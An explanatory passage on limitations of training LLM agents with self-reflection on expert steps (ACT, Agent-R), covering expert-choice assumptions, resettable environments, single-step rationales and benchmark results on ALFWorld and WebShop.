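### Expert actions, an environment and single steps

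Self-reflection needs no reward, but it needs an expert, whose choice is treated as correct at every step. If the expert chose badly, the model still writes a rationale justifying the choice. Some of the human shoppers in the WebShop data took poor routes, so Zhang and colleagues used only short trajectories for the rationales, which left 6,235 of 15,464 steps.

The method also requires an interactive environment that can return to each recorded state and try a different action. Trying three alternatives at each of the 21,031 expert steps in ALFWorld takes about 63,000 extra actions. This is easy in a simulation but not possible on live websites or recorded pages. ACT doesn't use the results of the alternatives, so researchers could in principle apply it to recordings such as Mind2Web if they first removed alternatives that were also correct.

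Each rationale covers a single step. The agent sees the immediate result of an alternative but doesn't continue from there, so it never sees a whole attempt fail. If it books an expensive flight on the first day of a trip, the environment shows how much money remains, but the agent won't find out that this is too little for the hotel on the third night. Zhang and colleagues list such delayed consequences as an open problem.

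Agent-R, another baseline in the rerun, comes closer to learning from failed attempts. It lets the agent continue on its own, then finds the first step where the agent departed from the expert. The training example contains the mistaken steps, a reflection, the correction and the rest of the expert's route. With Olmo-3-7B, Agent-R raised the ALFWorld score from 62.6 to 66.4, whereas grounded rationales had lowered it. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the ALFWorld score slightly but lowered the scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld.
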